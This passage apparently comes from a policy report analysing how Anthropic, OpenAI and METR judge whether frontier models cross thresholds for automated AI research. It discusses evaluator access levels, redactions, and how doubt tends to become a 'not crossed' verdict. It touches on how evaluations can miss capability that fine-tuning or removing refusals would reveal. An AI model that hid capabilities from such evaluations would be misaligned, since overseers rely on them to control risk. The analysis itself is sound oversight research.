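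Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models make them about 12 times as productive, which is consistent with a doubling. But METR (2026) suspected that the fourfold gain staff reported in an earlier survey was overstated, so this report is weak evidence for a doubling.

An auditor should also compare the wording of the threshold with the wording of the verdict. The threshold in Anthropic's policy depends on whether the reasons for a speed-up plausibly include automation. The Mythos 5.1 system card changes this to whether they "likely relate" to automation, and the verdict mentions only "AI-attributable" acceleration. Each wording requires more evidence than the one before it to count the threshold as crossed. The baseline also matters, because the policy compares progress with the fastest pace that Anthropic sustained without much help from AI, and a faster baseline than METR's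 would give a ratio below 2.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but called it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold by then. Both can be true because the threshold is meant as an early warning, so models can cross it while the risk is still low. This is a good reason for a company to admit early that it is unsure whether its models have crossed the threshold.

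### OpenAI's lower threshold

In November 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the company's High level for AI self-improvement but GPT-6.2 Sol does not. This does not show that Astra is better at research than Mythos 5.2, because the two models' developers set their thresholds in different places.

Anthropic's threshold lies between OpenAI's two levels. Mythos 5.1 might well meet the High standard of a capable engineering assistant, since METR expected it to speed up researchers noticeably and automate limited parts of their work. A company that doubled its pace of progress would cross Anthropic's threshold but remain well short of the fivefold speed-up OpenAI counts as Critical.

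A definite answer is easier to reach for the lower threshold, because people can observe whether a model works like a capable assistant, while a doubling of progress is visible only in trends over many months. The two findings also show that OpenAI's procedure can produce either answer for models released at about the same time.

### What outside evaluators could see

Outside evaluators can check more than a reader can, depending on what the developer gives them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, separate access to the model, information about it, and time. They define three levels:

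| Level | Access to the model | Information |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send requests and read the answers | Minimal |
| AL2 | Grey-box: see some of the model's internal workings | Substantial |
| AL3 | White-box: see all of them and fine-tune the model | Comprehensive |

How much access an evaluator needs depends on the verdict. One success through an ordinary interface can show that a model has a capability, so AL1 may be enough to confirm "ruled in". To check "ruled out", an evaluator must test whether fine-tuning or removing refusals would reveal more capability, which usually takes greater access and more time. Charnock and colleagues expect wider access to reduce false negatives for this reason. Wider access also makes leaks of trade secrets or model weights more likely, though they think secure interfaces and legal agreements can probably contain that risk.

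Evaluators' time with a model varies widely. Two groups had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. For Mythos 5.1, METR had ten business days of access through an interface that showed the model's reasoning. Anthropic also provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made a researcher available for an interview. So METR had black-box access to the model but far more than minimal information about it.

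METR found the model strong on tasks with quick, clear feedback and below expert level on two tests that require judgement. These findings were consistent with Anthropic's own assessment, as Anthropic said. But METR had noted that its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance" with any particular threshold, so its findings don't count as a second verdict.

An auditor should also ask who could change the outside evaluator's text. Anthropic could edit METR's summaries for Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2, and METR signed off on both final texts. In the Mythos 5.2 summary, METR (2026) again thought full automation of AI research was unlikely but was uncertain. Anthropic could even have vetoed an October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed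 none of their conclusions.

The terms were better for the November assessment. Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted it. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR published a list of the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to trust METR's summary of the redacted evidence, much of which METR warned was open to several interpretations.

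### Why developers rely on judgement

Anthropic does not let test scores decide the verdict because it worries that short, self-contained automated tests miss general improvements that make all biological research more productive. The tests may also miss the difficulties of using a model in a real laboratory. A score can therefore be too reassuring or too alarming. Even experienced scientists find it hard to get the most from a model, so a fixed test may reflect the tester's skill more than the model's ability.

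Fixed tests also become outdated quickly. Anthropic no longer runs its older automated tests of AI research because recent models have exceeded the best human results on many of them. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

These are good reasons to use judgement, but a developer should still state in advance what would change it. Anthropic did this with the 85% mark on CoBench, a test built from its own daily work. It could do the same for expert opinion by announcing, for example, that two ratings of 4 from independent biologists would move CB-2 to "cannot rule out". The experts would still use their judgement, and readers could check whether the company had followed its rule.

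### Does doubt turn into "not crossed"?

The news site gentic.news reports an argument that measurement gaps create a "structural downward bias" towards finding that a model has not crossed a threshold. The CB-2 and AI research verdicts fit this description, because in both cases Anthropic's confidence fell from one model to the next while the recorded answer stayed the same.

In other cases, doubt led to caution. Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 when it could not rule out the need for them, and OpenAI treated Astra as possibly Critical in cybersecurity before it had proof. These cases differ because of where the burden of proof lay. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to show that a model was far enough below a threshold. By contrast, its current threshold for AI research "is met if we determine" that one of the two conditions holds, so the threshold is not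 met if the company cannot determine that. The bias therefore comes from the wording of the rule, and a developer can remove it by changing the wording.

The proposed remedy is to add warning levels between the existing thresholds, as the LessWrong post *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels?* suggests for biology. According to gentic.news, such levels would reverse the asymmetry in favour of caution. They would help in one respect, since evidence too weak to establish CB-2 might be enough to establish a lower level, so the developer would have to act sooner.

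But if the developer must still prove that a model has reached the lower warning level, doubt about that level will also count as "not crossed". Anthropic's threshold for AI research was already an early warning, and the November dispute was about whether the company had reached it. A warning level reverses the burden of proof only if its safeguards apply until the developer shows that the model is below it.
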